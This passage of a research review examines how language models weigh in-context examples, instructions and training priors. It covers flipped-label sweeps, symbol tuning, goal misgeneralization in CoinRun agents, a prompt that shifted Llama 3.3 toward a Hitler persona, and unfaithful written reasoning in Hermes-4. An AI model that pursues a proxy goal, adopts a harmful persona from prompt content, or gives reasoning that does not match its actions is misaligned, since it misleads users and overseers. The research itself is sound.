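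The film reviews also show how narrow a small model's learning can be. The next table gives the accuracy of four InstructGPT models with "foo" and "bar" as labels. The test reviews in the last column came from Rotten Tomatoes, while the examples came from a different collection.

| Model, in assumed order of size | Test reviews from the same dataset (%) | Test reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (%) |
|---|---|---|
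| text-ada-001 | 80 | 54 |
| text-babbage-001 | 91 | 63 |
| text-curie-001 | 94 | 90 |
| text-davinci-001 | 93 | 93 |

The two smaller models apparently learned something that held for one collection of reviews but not for film reviews in general.

The third model, text-curie-001, could learn the rule, since it scored 94% with the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, around 20% of its answers matched the examples, a drop of 74 points. It had trouble only when the label words already had meanings. Text-davinci-001 scored about the same with the unrelated labels, so a larger model had little room to learn this rule better. If larger models reverse more of their answers on film reviews, the reason must be something other than better learning of the rule.

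Pan and colleagues separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new one, using sixteen datasets and GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. To test recognition, they used random labels, and accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the two 350-million-parameter models beat guessing by about 5 and 10 points with eight examples. To test learning, they used abstract labels such as digits, and accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. It rose more steeply on sentiment tasks than on the harder tasks of judging whether one text implies another.

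The two studies ran very similar experiments on davinci, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, but their results support opposite conclusions about size. Pan and colleagues found that with sixteen examples, davinci did as well with abstract labels as with natural ones. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than any other GPT-3 model when "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels. The studies used different labels and datasets, which may explain the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' study, davinci may also have matched its natural-label score partly because that score was low on the harder tasks.

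### Does the ability appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues call the overriding of priors an emergent ability, one absent in small models and present in large ones. However, they measured it by accuracy, which can make a steady change look like a jump. For example, four hypothetical models of increasing size might have average log-odds of −3, −1, +1 and +3 for the flipped answer. Each model always gives the more probable answer, and its log-odds for individual items follow a bell curve around its average.

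| Average log-odds | Flipped answers if items are similar (standard deviation 1) | Flipped answers if items vary widely (standard deviation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | 16% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% |
| +1 | 84% | 63% |
| +3 | 99.9% | 84% |

The log-odds rise by the same amount at each step. But if the items are similar, most of the change in the answers comes between the second and third models, and an experimenter who counted answers might conclude that the third model had gained a new ability. If the items vary widely, the same models seem to improve gradually.

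Gao and Gao measured log-odds in Qwen3 models after twelve examples with swapped labels, and the results show no such jump. The log-odds rose with each increase in model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with the largest rise at the last step. These are only four small models, so there could still be a threshold at a larger size. The accuracies from 2023 can't establish a threshold either, because only the PaLM models differed in size alone, and there were just three of them.

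### Three explanations for the effect of size

Larger models may simply be better at learning the rule in the examples. The results with abstract labels support this explanation, as does the smaller models' performance on RTE with "foo" and "bar". The explanation can't account for text-curie-001, which learned the rule for film reviews but didn't apply it when the labels were flipped.

Another possibility is that larger models give the examples more weight relative to the prior. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger priors, so the influence of the examples would have to grow more than that of the prior. An experimenter could test this directly by splitting the log-odds for each model size into *R*, the part that follows the examples, and *P*, the part that follows the usual meaning of the labels.

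Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, propose that larger models pick up more of everything in the prompt, including noise. They prove this for two simplified models. One is a single layer of attention that learns to predict a number from a list of features. Its size is the number of independent directions in the data that it can use, written *r*. The best small model keeps the directions along which the data varies most, and a larger one adds less important directions. If the important ones are enough for the task, the extra error of a model of size *r*′ over a smaller one of size *r* is roughly

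extra error ≈ ((*r*′ − *r*) / *M*) · (*S* + *σ*²),

where *M* is the number of examples, *S* the strength of the true signal and *σ*² the amount of random noise in the labels. With sixteen examples, ten extra directions add 10/16 of (*S* + *σ*²) to the error. With 160 examples, they add a tenth of that.

This explains why random label errors might scatter a larger model's answers more, but not why small models hold on to the usual meaning of flipped labels. In the simplified model, the prediction is proportional to the labels in the prompt, so reversing all the labels reverses the prediction at every size. Reversing a random share *f* of them multiplies the average prediction by 1 − 2*f*, which puts the switch point at one half at every size. The theory contains no prior that favours a rule over its opposite. In the other simplified model, which sorts inputs into two groups, the terms come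 in pairs that leave the answer unchanged when every label is reversed, again at every size.

Shi and colleagues also ran flipped-label sweeps on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using sixteen examples. As in the 2023 experiment, the larger models lost more accuracy. In a separate test, they added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and measured final-layer attention between the labels and the text. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. This fits their theory, but they compared only two models and didn't show that the extra attention changed any answers.

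Other evidence suggests the opposite. Wei and colleagues replaced a growing share of the words in their prompts with other words. Small models' accuracy fell to chance once 25% to 50% of the words had changed, while large models usually stayed above chance until 75% to 100% had changed. In Pan and colleagues' tests, accuracy with random labels stayed flat as model size increased, and the gap between random and correct labels grew because larger models did better with correct ones.

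### Instruction tuning strengthens the usual meanings

Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM shows the effect of training more clearly, because Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning. When the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 points higher on average than PaLM-8B, and almost as high as PaLM-62B. When the labels were flipped, every Flan-PaLM model followed the labels' usual meanings more often than the PaLM model of the same size, on every dataset.

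Performance with unrelated labels measures *R* alone, and performance with flipped labels measures *R* − *P*. If instruction tuning raised *R* but lowered *R* − *P*, it must have raised *P* by more than it raised *R*. Wei and colleagues reach the same conclusion without this notation. The conclusion holds for the averages but not for every task. On SUBJ, which separates subjective from objective sentences, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 23 points lower than PaLM-8B with "foo" and "bar" as labels, so it may have kept the ordinary labels on that task partly because it learned less from the examples.

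The effect also depends on the kind of tuning. The model that followed flipped labels most clearly, text-davinci-002, belongs to an instruction-tuned family, so a model trained to follow instructions can still reverse most of its answers. Wei and colleagues didn't compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference. The large Llama chat models in Shi and colleagues' sweeps also lost accuracy as more labels were flipped, though the pattern was as strong or stronger in the versions without chat training. The figures in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* likewise imply only a moderate difference for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, where *w* was 0.65 before instruction tuning and 0.53 after.

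### Training on arbitrary labels

Instruction tuning may strengthen a model's reliance on the usual meanings of labels because its tasks rarely require the examples. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, a model can answer without looking at the labelled reviews. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets in a way that meant it had to learn from the examples. They left out the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of characters.

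They then tested the models on eleven other datasets, with eight examples in the prompt when a task had two labels. The first two result columns show average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%. The last column shows the gain in answers that matched flipped labels, for the six two-label datasets only.

| Model | Usual labels, with instructions (%) | Unrelated labels, no instructions (%) | Gain in following flipped labels (points) |
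|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 44.2 → 52.8 | 26.5 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 33.7 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 58.1 → 63.6 | 34.0 |

The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels, so the models applied what they learned from arbitrary labels to familiar words with reversed meanings. Some of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain may reflect damage to what it knew, since its accuracy with the usual labels fell. Damage is unlikely to explain the gains of the two larger models, which became slightly more accurate with the usual labels.

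Even after these gains, the models on average followed flipped labels at a rate not significantly better than guessing. If Flan-PaLM-540B reached about 50% after gaining 34 points, it had followed flipped labels on only about one item in six before symbol tuning. Symbol tuning therefore brought the models roughly to the switch point, and clearly past it on only some datasets. It also returned them to about the level of PaLM before instruction tuning, or slightly above it. The 2023 sweep used four times as many examples per class, so the rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

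The team also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data. A mixture with 16% symbol-tuning data produced most of the improvement with unrelated labels, but models kept following flipped labels more often as that share increased. One interpretation is that models quickly learn to use the examples, while the influence of familiar word meanings weakens more slowly.

### Pictures that contradict what a model expects

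*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) extends the question to models that take images as well as text. The researchers edited pictures so that a single detail contradicted what a model would expect, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Asked how many legs the peacock has, a model often answers two. The examples in the prompt were other pictures with correct answers, about half of them edited where possible. These answers contradicted the habit of answering from general knowledge instead of from the picture.

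On edited pictures, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy was 27.2 percentage points higher with sixteen examples than with none. On ordinary pictures, it was 2.9 points higher. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 15.1 points higher on edited pictures and 1.6 points lower on ordinary ones. The next table shows the change on edited pictures, in percentage points, for each task and model size.

| Task | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
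|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction an object faces | +8.5 | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position of one object relative to another | +1.2 | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

(The study's text swaps the two largest models' gains for object direction. The values here come from its table of results and fit the overall accuracies reported there.)

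The two larger models gained more than the two smaller ones on every task, but gains didn't always increase with size. In counting, the 32B model gained more than the 235B model. Both models also lost 6 to 7 points on ordinary pictures of animals, where their general knowledge had been right, apparently because they had begun to rely more on their imperfect counting. In a separate test with 8 to 16 simple shapes and no animals, examples didn't reliably improve counting. A small gain can therefore mean that a model lacks the skill, even if its prior is weak.

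Models of similar size also differed. The next table covers five model families and combines results for edited and ordinary pictures. The last column shows each gain divided by the share of answers that were wrong without examples.

| Model | No examples (%) | 16 examples (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9 | 79.6 | 9.7 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1 | 64.7 | 15.5 | 30% |
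| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1 | 74.5 | 30.3 | 54% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4 | 70.6 | 18.3 | 38% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2 | 86.6 | 11.5 | 46% |

Gemma-4 ranks fourth by points gained but second by the share of its errors removed, because it started with fewer errors. Qwen3.5, the smallest of the five models, improved most by both measures.

### Relying on common words

A model also has a more basic prior, which is how often each word appears in text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, a paper from September, found a way to measure how much a prediction depends on it. They split the model's final internal state into a part that encodes word frequency and a part that depends on the context, which gives

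*P*(word) ∝ (frequency of the word)^*λ* × (support from the context).

Word frequency has its full effect when *λ* is 1 and none when *λ* is 0. *λ* falls as a passage continues and gives the model more context. Late in the passages, the size of *λ* was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of internal values a model has per token, so doubling that number cut *λ* to about a quarter. The size of *λ* was also significantly smaller in 12 of 13 models with extra training in reasoning or mathematics than in the models they were built from.

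These results fit the idea that larger models rely more on context, but *λ* measures the influence of word frequency, while flipped labels contradict a model's prior about which label suits the input. If "positive" is twice as common as "negative" and *λ* is 0.2, word frequency adds only 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, to the log-odds of "positive". The preference for calling a dull film "negative" can be many times stronger. A lower *λ* should therefore reduce a model's bias towards common label words, but it does little to explain why a model would accept flipped labels.

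Liu, Arora and colleagues also changed *λ* directly while models solved school mathematics problems. Reducing it to 65% of its normal value removed about 14% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's errors. The best setting improved all nine models, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant. Improvement at the best setting is also weak evidence, because when many settings are tried, one will usually beat the original by chance.

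### No single direction for false documents

When a document states a false fact, larger or more capable models aren't consistently more likely to follow it. Claude Opus resisted false documents more than GPT-4o in ClashEval, and GPT-4 resisted them more than ChatGPT in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence more often than Llama 4 Maverick did in Jeripity Venkata's test. The companies haven't published the sizes of most of these models, so the results can't be ordered by size.

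The difference between the tasks may explain the lack of a trend. Most current models can easily find a name in a short document, so a larger model gains little. The outcome then depends mainly on how much the model learned in pretraining and how much probability it assigns to the false claim. Learning a reversed rule from thirty-two examples is harder, so larger models have more room to improve. If this explanation is right, size should have a weaker effect on an easier labelling task.

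### What else differs between the models

A higher baseline accuracy can make a large model's curve look steeper than a small model's, even when both reverse the same share of their answers. A model that starts at 90% accuracy and reverses every answer falls to 10%, while one that starts at 60% falls only to 40%. Both have a *w* of 1, but the second curve looks nearly flat. This may partly explain the flat curves of small models in 2023 and Shi and colleagues' finding that larger models lose more accuracy.

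Prior strength usually varies with size too, and neither sweep recorded the starting log-odds that would have measured it.

Training data can matter as much as size. Wei and colleagues tested whether models could learn to classify lists of numbers by a hidden rule, a task in which the label words have no usual meaning. The largest Codex model could classify lists of up to 64 numbers, while the smaller ones did no better than guessing when lists reached about 16 numbers. PaLM-540B did no better than PaLM-8B, so size alone was not enough to improve performance.

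Models also differ in how much training they received. The symbol-tuning study included a version of Flan-PaLM-62B pretrained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 780 billion. Before symbol tuning, this version's accuracy was 3 points higher than the standard version's with the usual labels and instructions, but only half a point higher with unrelated labels and no instructions. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities to recognise tasks and to learn new ones compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. Two models of the same size could therefore respond differently to flipped labels because their training stopped at different points.

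The prompt's wording can favour one size of model over another. Most of the 2023 tests marked the text "Input" and the label "Output". When prompts with "foo" and "bar" as labels used more descriptive markers, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets tested, while the largest was nearly unaffected. A comparison with only the descriptive wording would have exaggerated the difference between them. Requiring one-word answers can also cause problems. Flan-PaLM scored close to 0% on most datasets after one "foo" and one "bar" example, probably because it gave neither word as its answer.

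The sweeps by Wei and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Gao and Gao include no frontier model from 2026, and none of them lets a model write out its reasoning before giving the label. A reasoning model could write that the examples are reversed, which might move its switch point to just a few examples. It could equally treat the labels as mistakes and correct them. Measuring the log-odds before and after the reasoning would show which happens.

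To compare models fairly, an experimenter could use only the items that every model answers correctly before seeing conflicting evidence. This equalises baseline accuracy but selects easy items, on which priors are probably strongest. All the models may switch later than they would on the full dataset, so the experimenter should report the number of excluded items for each model.

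## Inferring whether a model follows instructions or habits

The rules "do what the prompt asks" and "do what was usual in training" predict the same behaviour unless a test is designed to separate them. A graded test shows how strong the conflict must be before the model switches from one rule to the other. For example, a model might follow an instruction despite eight contrary examples but not despite sixteen. Concluding that the model generally puts habit before instruction requires a further inference about situations the test didn't include.

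### A coin at the end of every level

An experiment with game-playing programs has the same logic. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

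The agents could still play the game well. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it is if the agent is following a movement rule with no goal. An agent misgeneralizes if it earns little reward but its paths are more probable under the first assumption. In a small grid world, the log-odds in favour of a goal were about +16 for a path to the place where the reward used to be, and −3 for a path on which the agent got stuck. The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments.

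An agent that runs to the end could be trying to move right or to reach the wall there, so the experimenters made the wall passable. The agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "move right" over "go to the wall". However, the critic, the part of the training program that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so two parts of the same trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

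Langosco and colleagues also varied the strength of the conflict by changing how often the coin was in a random place during training. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomization reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and those agents could find coins anywhere. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, agents kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

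These curves resemble the ones from prompt experiments, but each amount of randomization produces a different agent, so they show how much varied experience it takes to prevent a habit from forming. A prompt experiment leaves the weights fixed and shows how much it takes to override a habit the model already has. The CoinRun agents also received no instructions, so running past the coin wasn't disobedience.

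### Three contests that look alike

Prompt experiments can set three different pairs of influences against each other.

| Contest | Example | What a model that resists the change has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction against habit | "Give the opposite of the true sentiment", with no examples | It gives the usual answer despite an explicit request |
| Examples against habit | Flipped film reviews, with no instruction | It gives the usual answer despite a hint |
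| Instruction against examples | "Always answer USA", followed by turns that answer "EU" | It keeps to an explicit request despite repeated violations |

In the first row, resistance is a failure to follow instructions. In the second it is neither a failure nor a success, and in the third it is a success. Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels belongs in the second row, so it doesn't show that instruction tuning made the model worse at following instructions.

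### Instructions that reverse a familiar task

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022 for tasks on which larger models do worse, included two early tests of whether models follow instructions or habits. In one, the prompt redefined a familiar symbol, such as π, and asked a question that depended on the new definition. In the other, the prompt asked for a well-known saying with an unusual last word. Larger models tended to use the familiar value or phrase more often than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned it better.

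Newer models show the opposite trend in Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. The study gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models the same items with an ordinary instruction and with an unusual one, which asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. Its failure rate is

IFFR = *P*(usual answer under the unusual instruction | right answer under the ordinary instruction).

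The table gives this rate for one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

| Model size | Wrong option, ARC-Challenge (%) | Opposite sentiment, Rotten Tomatoes (%) | Twice the answer, MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2B | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4B | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9B | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27B | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

Restricting the rate to items the model can solve matters most for large models. On another sentiment dataset, the 27B model gave the true label for 10.0% of texts when told to give the opposite, but its IFFR was 2.7%. Most of the difference comes from texts the model normally mislabels, where following the instruction reverses its wrong label and produces the true one.

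The columns have different baselines. A model choosing at random would have an IFFR of 25% in the first column and 50% in the second. In the third, any number except the original answer counts as a success, so an arithmetic mistake can count as following the instruction. The 2B model's 21.5% is also based on very few problems, because it solved only about 11 of the 180 under the ordinary instruction. The arithmetic results for the small models are therefore weak evidence that they followed the request to double the answer.

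### Coin flips and biographical facts

In the second contest, examples oppose a habit without any instruction. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that language models assign to heads. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. When the prompt stated a different bias, such as a coin that lands on heads 20% of the time, models without instruction tuning mostly ignored it and still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Instruction-tuned models followed the stated bias more closely, especially when it was 0% or 100%.

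Listing flips corrected the predictions better than stating the coin's bias. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although some error remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues conclude that examples outweigh explicit statements, but their experiments compare how well each corrects the preference for heads. They don't test a prompt that states one bias and lists flips showing another. A statement about how a coin behaves is also a claim rather than an instruction, so a model that ignores it isn't failing to follow instructions.

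Examples can also change far more than the answers they demonstrate. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B. The answers were in the first person and individually harmless, such as a remark about a birthplace or favourite music. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. The share of answers that matched Hitler's identity followed an S-curve, reaching 50% at about six facts and nearly 100% by fifteen. Bigelow and colleagues' equation fitted the curve well.

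The model's answers to unrelated questions changed too. A second language model rated their acceptability from 0 to 100, and the average rating fell from about 92 to 53 after roughly ten facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from 91 to 74. The examples therefore seem to have moved the model towards a whole character, not just particular biographical answers. Other material, such as names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, produced almost no change even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to point to a character that was already well represented in training.

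They also varied training and prompt together, training GPT-4.1 on the biographical facts and then adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt to reverse the effect. These answers recovered 68% of the loss in the acceptability rating after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. Unlike in a prompt sweep alone, the experimenters know where the habit came from and how much training produced it.

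### An instruction against up to fifty contrary turns

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested the third contest directly. At the start of a conversation, the user asks the model to answer every question a certain way, such as with the word "USA". The experimenters then insert 1 to 50 turns in which the assistant does something else, such as answering "EU", before the user asks a new question. Five conditions used fixed answers like these, and eight required a full response, for example a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French.

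The table shows seven of the thirteen models. The percentages are averages over twelve conversation lengths. The switch point is the first length tested at which the model followed the instruction at most half the time.

| Model | Fixed answers: instruction followed (%) | Switch point (turns) | Full responses: instruction followed (%) | Switch point (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | Above 50 | 70 | 22 |
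| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In some of these conditions, the model's habits from training also favor one of the answers. In one, the instruction is to say "I love being helpful" and the inserted turns say "I hate being helpful", while another swaps the two statements. A similar pair concerns whether the Earth is round. Claude Opus followed the instruction 87% of the time when the instruction agreed with its training and 6% of the time when it didn't, so its average of 49% isn't representative of either case.

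These two rates can be used to roughly separate the effects of the instruction, the examples and the habit. Let *I*, *E* and *H* be the strengths of these effects in log-odds. The log-odds of following the instruction are *I* − *E* + *H* when it agrees with the habit and *I* − *E* − *H* when it doesn't. The rates of 87% and 6% correspond to log-odds of about +1.9 and −2.8, so *H* is about 2.3 (half the difference) and *I* − *E* is about −0.4 (half the sum). For Opus, then, the instruction and examples nearly cancelled out, and habit mostly decided the answer. The estimate is crude because the rates combine different statements and conversation lengths.

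The habit's influence also depended on the form of the answer. When the models were told to work a liking or dislike of being helpful into a longer answer, Opus followed the two instructions at rates only one percentage point apart. Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

Each contrary turn also moves the instruction further from the final question, and this design doesn't separate that effect from the first. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) show in *Position, Role or Label?* that placement can matter a great deal. In their tests of 14 models, the first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in a single message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. A control conversation with the same number of unrelated turns would show how much of the decline in Camassa and Shiller's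 experiment comes from distance.

### One sentence against a new definition

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) used a single sentence to tell Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then measured how likely it was to complete a sentence with each word. They tested 870 ordered pairs of words. In the paper's example, the model is told to read "letter" as "mouse" and has to finish "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

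Next, the experimenters added a sentence between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, without saying that it had anything to do with the definition.

| Instruction | Added sentence | Effect on the instructed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | Reversed |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversed |
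| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakened |

Repetition alone can't explain all four results. In the last row, the sentence repeats the word the instruction favours, but that word becomes less probable. The added sentences also had little effect without an instruction. The model's choice therefore depended on how the sentence related to the definition. That interaction could still come from a simpler process than working out what the user meant, and the study tested only one model.

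The instruction also asks the model to interpret a word differently, while the test measures which word the model writes. A person told to read "letter" as "mouse" could still call a mouse a "mouse" without disobeying, and would have even more reason to if the next sentence used "mouse" in its ordinary sense. The reversal in the third row may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the prompt, so it isn't clear evidence that the model followed habit instead of the instruction.

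### When the model can't do what the prompt asks

One objection to this inference is that a model may give its usual answer because it can't produce the requested one. Farajidizaji and Raina partly address this by counting only items that the model solves when asked normally. This shows that the model can judge a review's sentiment, but not that it can then reverse its judgment. The experimenters switched reasoning off and read each label from the first token, so the models had to do both steps before writing anything.

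Success under one wording can provide the missing evidence that a model is able to do a task. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9B model had an average IFFR of 57.3% over three wordings of the request for the opposite sentiment, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. This is possible only if one of the three percentages was between about 2% and 6% and the other two averaged about 84%. The model therefore reversed nearly all the labels under one wording. It must have been able to reverse labels on this task when it failed under the other two, although it may have misunderstood those requests.

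No wording worked well for the 0.8B model on the sentiment tasks, so the model may be unable to follow the instructions there. A simple control would give it a label and ask for the opposite. If the model failed this control, the main test couldn't show a preference. The same is true if a model fails to learn unrelated labels, which are used to check whether it can learn from examples.

Inability is a much less plausible explanation for failures in Camassa and Shiller's fixed-answer conditions, since any of their models can print "USA". Even so, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average rate of following the instruction in those conditions from 17% to 64%, and Hermes-4's from 2% to 68%. (The study's main table gives 10%, not 17%, for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.) A result obtained without reasoning therefore may not hold for the same model with reasoning.

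### When a belief changes and the goal doesn't

A model might stop following the instruction while still aiming to do what the user wants, because the examples have changed its estimate of what that is. Camassa and Shiller quote written reasoning from Hermes-4 that fits this account. After 43 French translations, the model writes that the user asked for Russian but that the request was probably a mistake, and then answers in French.

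In another of their examples, Hermes-4 identifies the conflict between "USA" and "EU", writes that the answer should be "USA", and outputs "EU". If the written reasoning reflects what the model had concluded, a changed belief about the user's wishes can't explain the answer. But written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to how a model reaches its output, and the examples were selected, so they don't show how common such cases are.

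Asking the model also has problems. Camassa and Shiller had models predict, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the examples. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting "the examples" would have been right 73.2% of the time, because the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 13.8% of trials but followed it in 93.1%. Making a prediction also changed some models' behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following the instruction fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

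The best reply to this objection is to test what the two explanations predict. If a model has only misjudged what the user wants, a short correction such as "I did mean Russian" should restore the instructed behaviour, however many contrary turns came before. If those turns affect the answer in some other way, the correction should work less well as their number grows. The experimenter should use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model what the user wants, so that the question can't affect the answer being tested.

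The distinction matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a mistaken belief about one user's wishes should disappear once the evidence for it is gone. It makes no difference to a user who asked for Russian and received French.

### When the prompt leaves the user's wishes unclear

Flipped examples only hint at what the user wants, and even an instruction at the start of a conversation leaves some doubt. In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the user asks questions for up to 50 turns and never objects to the wrong kind of answer. A human assistant might take that as a sign that the user no longer cares about the original request.

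Models rarely point out conflicting instructions on their own. Laddha and colleagues searched replies for keyword patterns and found that, among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, no more than 2.92% mentioned a conflict or hedged. The reply alone therefore seldom shows whether the model treated the prompt as ambiguous.

This objection applies less to explicit requests. Farajidizaji and Raina's prompts include no examples, and one tells the model to identify the correct sentiment and output the incorrect label instead. That leaves little doubt about what the user wants, but the 0.8B model gave the true label for 94% to 98% of the texts it normally got right, depending on the dataset. Ambiguity in the request can't explain most of these failures to follow it.

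When a prompt contains both an instruction and examples, it should state which takes priority. One version can tell the model to follow the instruction wherever the examples differ, and another can tell it to follow the examples. This approach worked for false documents, where a model's answers to identical text changed greatly depending on which source the prompt told it to use. If the model's answers shift toward whichever source the prompt favors, the model can apply the rule, so any remaining failures are better evidence of habit.

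### When one model has several switch points

GPT-5.2 stopped following the instruction after one contrary turn with fixed answers, but only after 43 with full responses. Llama 3.3 followed it through all 50 turns with fixed answers, but stopped after 22 with full responses. Berczi and colleagues did not instruct Llama 3.3 to keep its identity, and in their study six biographical facts were enough to make it answer as someone else half the time. None of these numbers can be taken as a measure of a model's general preference for instructions over habits.

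Part of the variation seems to come from the form of the answers. Camassa and Shiller tested three models on two further tasks. In one, the models had to read each question and classify it with a single word, and they resisted about as well as in the fixed-answer conditions. In the other, they wrote a few sentences about a set topic while ignoring the question, and they resisted at least as well as in the full-response conditions. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varying the answers does more to keep a model following the instruction than engaging with the question does. Identical answers may be easier to copy.

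A model that holds to its instruction relatively well with fixed answers still tends to do so with full responses, even if its switch points are far apart. When all thirteen models are ranked by their average rates in each family of tasks, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.78. This supports comparing models on a broad set of tasks, but not predicting a model's switch point on a new task from its switch point on an old one.

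### A design that separates the three influences

A compact version of the test uses film reviews. The instruction specifies either ordinary or reversed labels, and the examples use either ordinary or reversed labels, which gives four combinations. Habit always favours the ordinary label. The table shows the log-odds of the instructed answer, and its last column uses the invented values *I* = 3, *E* = 2 and *H* = 1.5.

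| Instruction asks for | Examples show | Log-odds of the instructed answer | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | Ordinary labels | *I* + *E* + *H* | +6.5 |
| Reversed labels | Reversed labels | *I* + *E* − *H* | +3.5 |
| Ordinary labels | Reversed labels | *I* − *E* + *H* | +2.5 |
| Reversed labels | Ordinary labels | *I* − *E* − *H* | −0.5 |

Half the difference between the first two rows gives *H*, and half the difference between the first and third gives *E*. Half the sum of the first and last gives *I*, as does half the sum of the middle two. If these two estimates of *I* disagree, the influences aren't simply additive. For instance, ordinary examples might make a request for reversed labels look like a mistake, so that examples and habit together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate ones. Camassa and Shiller's conditions correspond to the last two rows,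 so they yield *H* but can't separate *I* from *E*.

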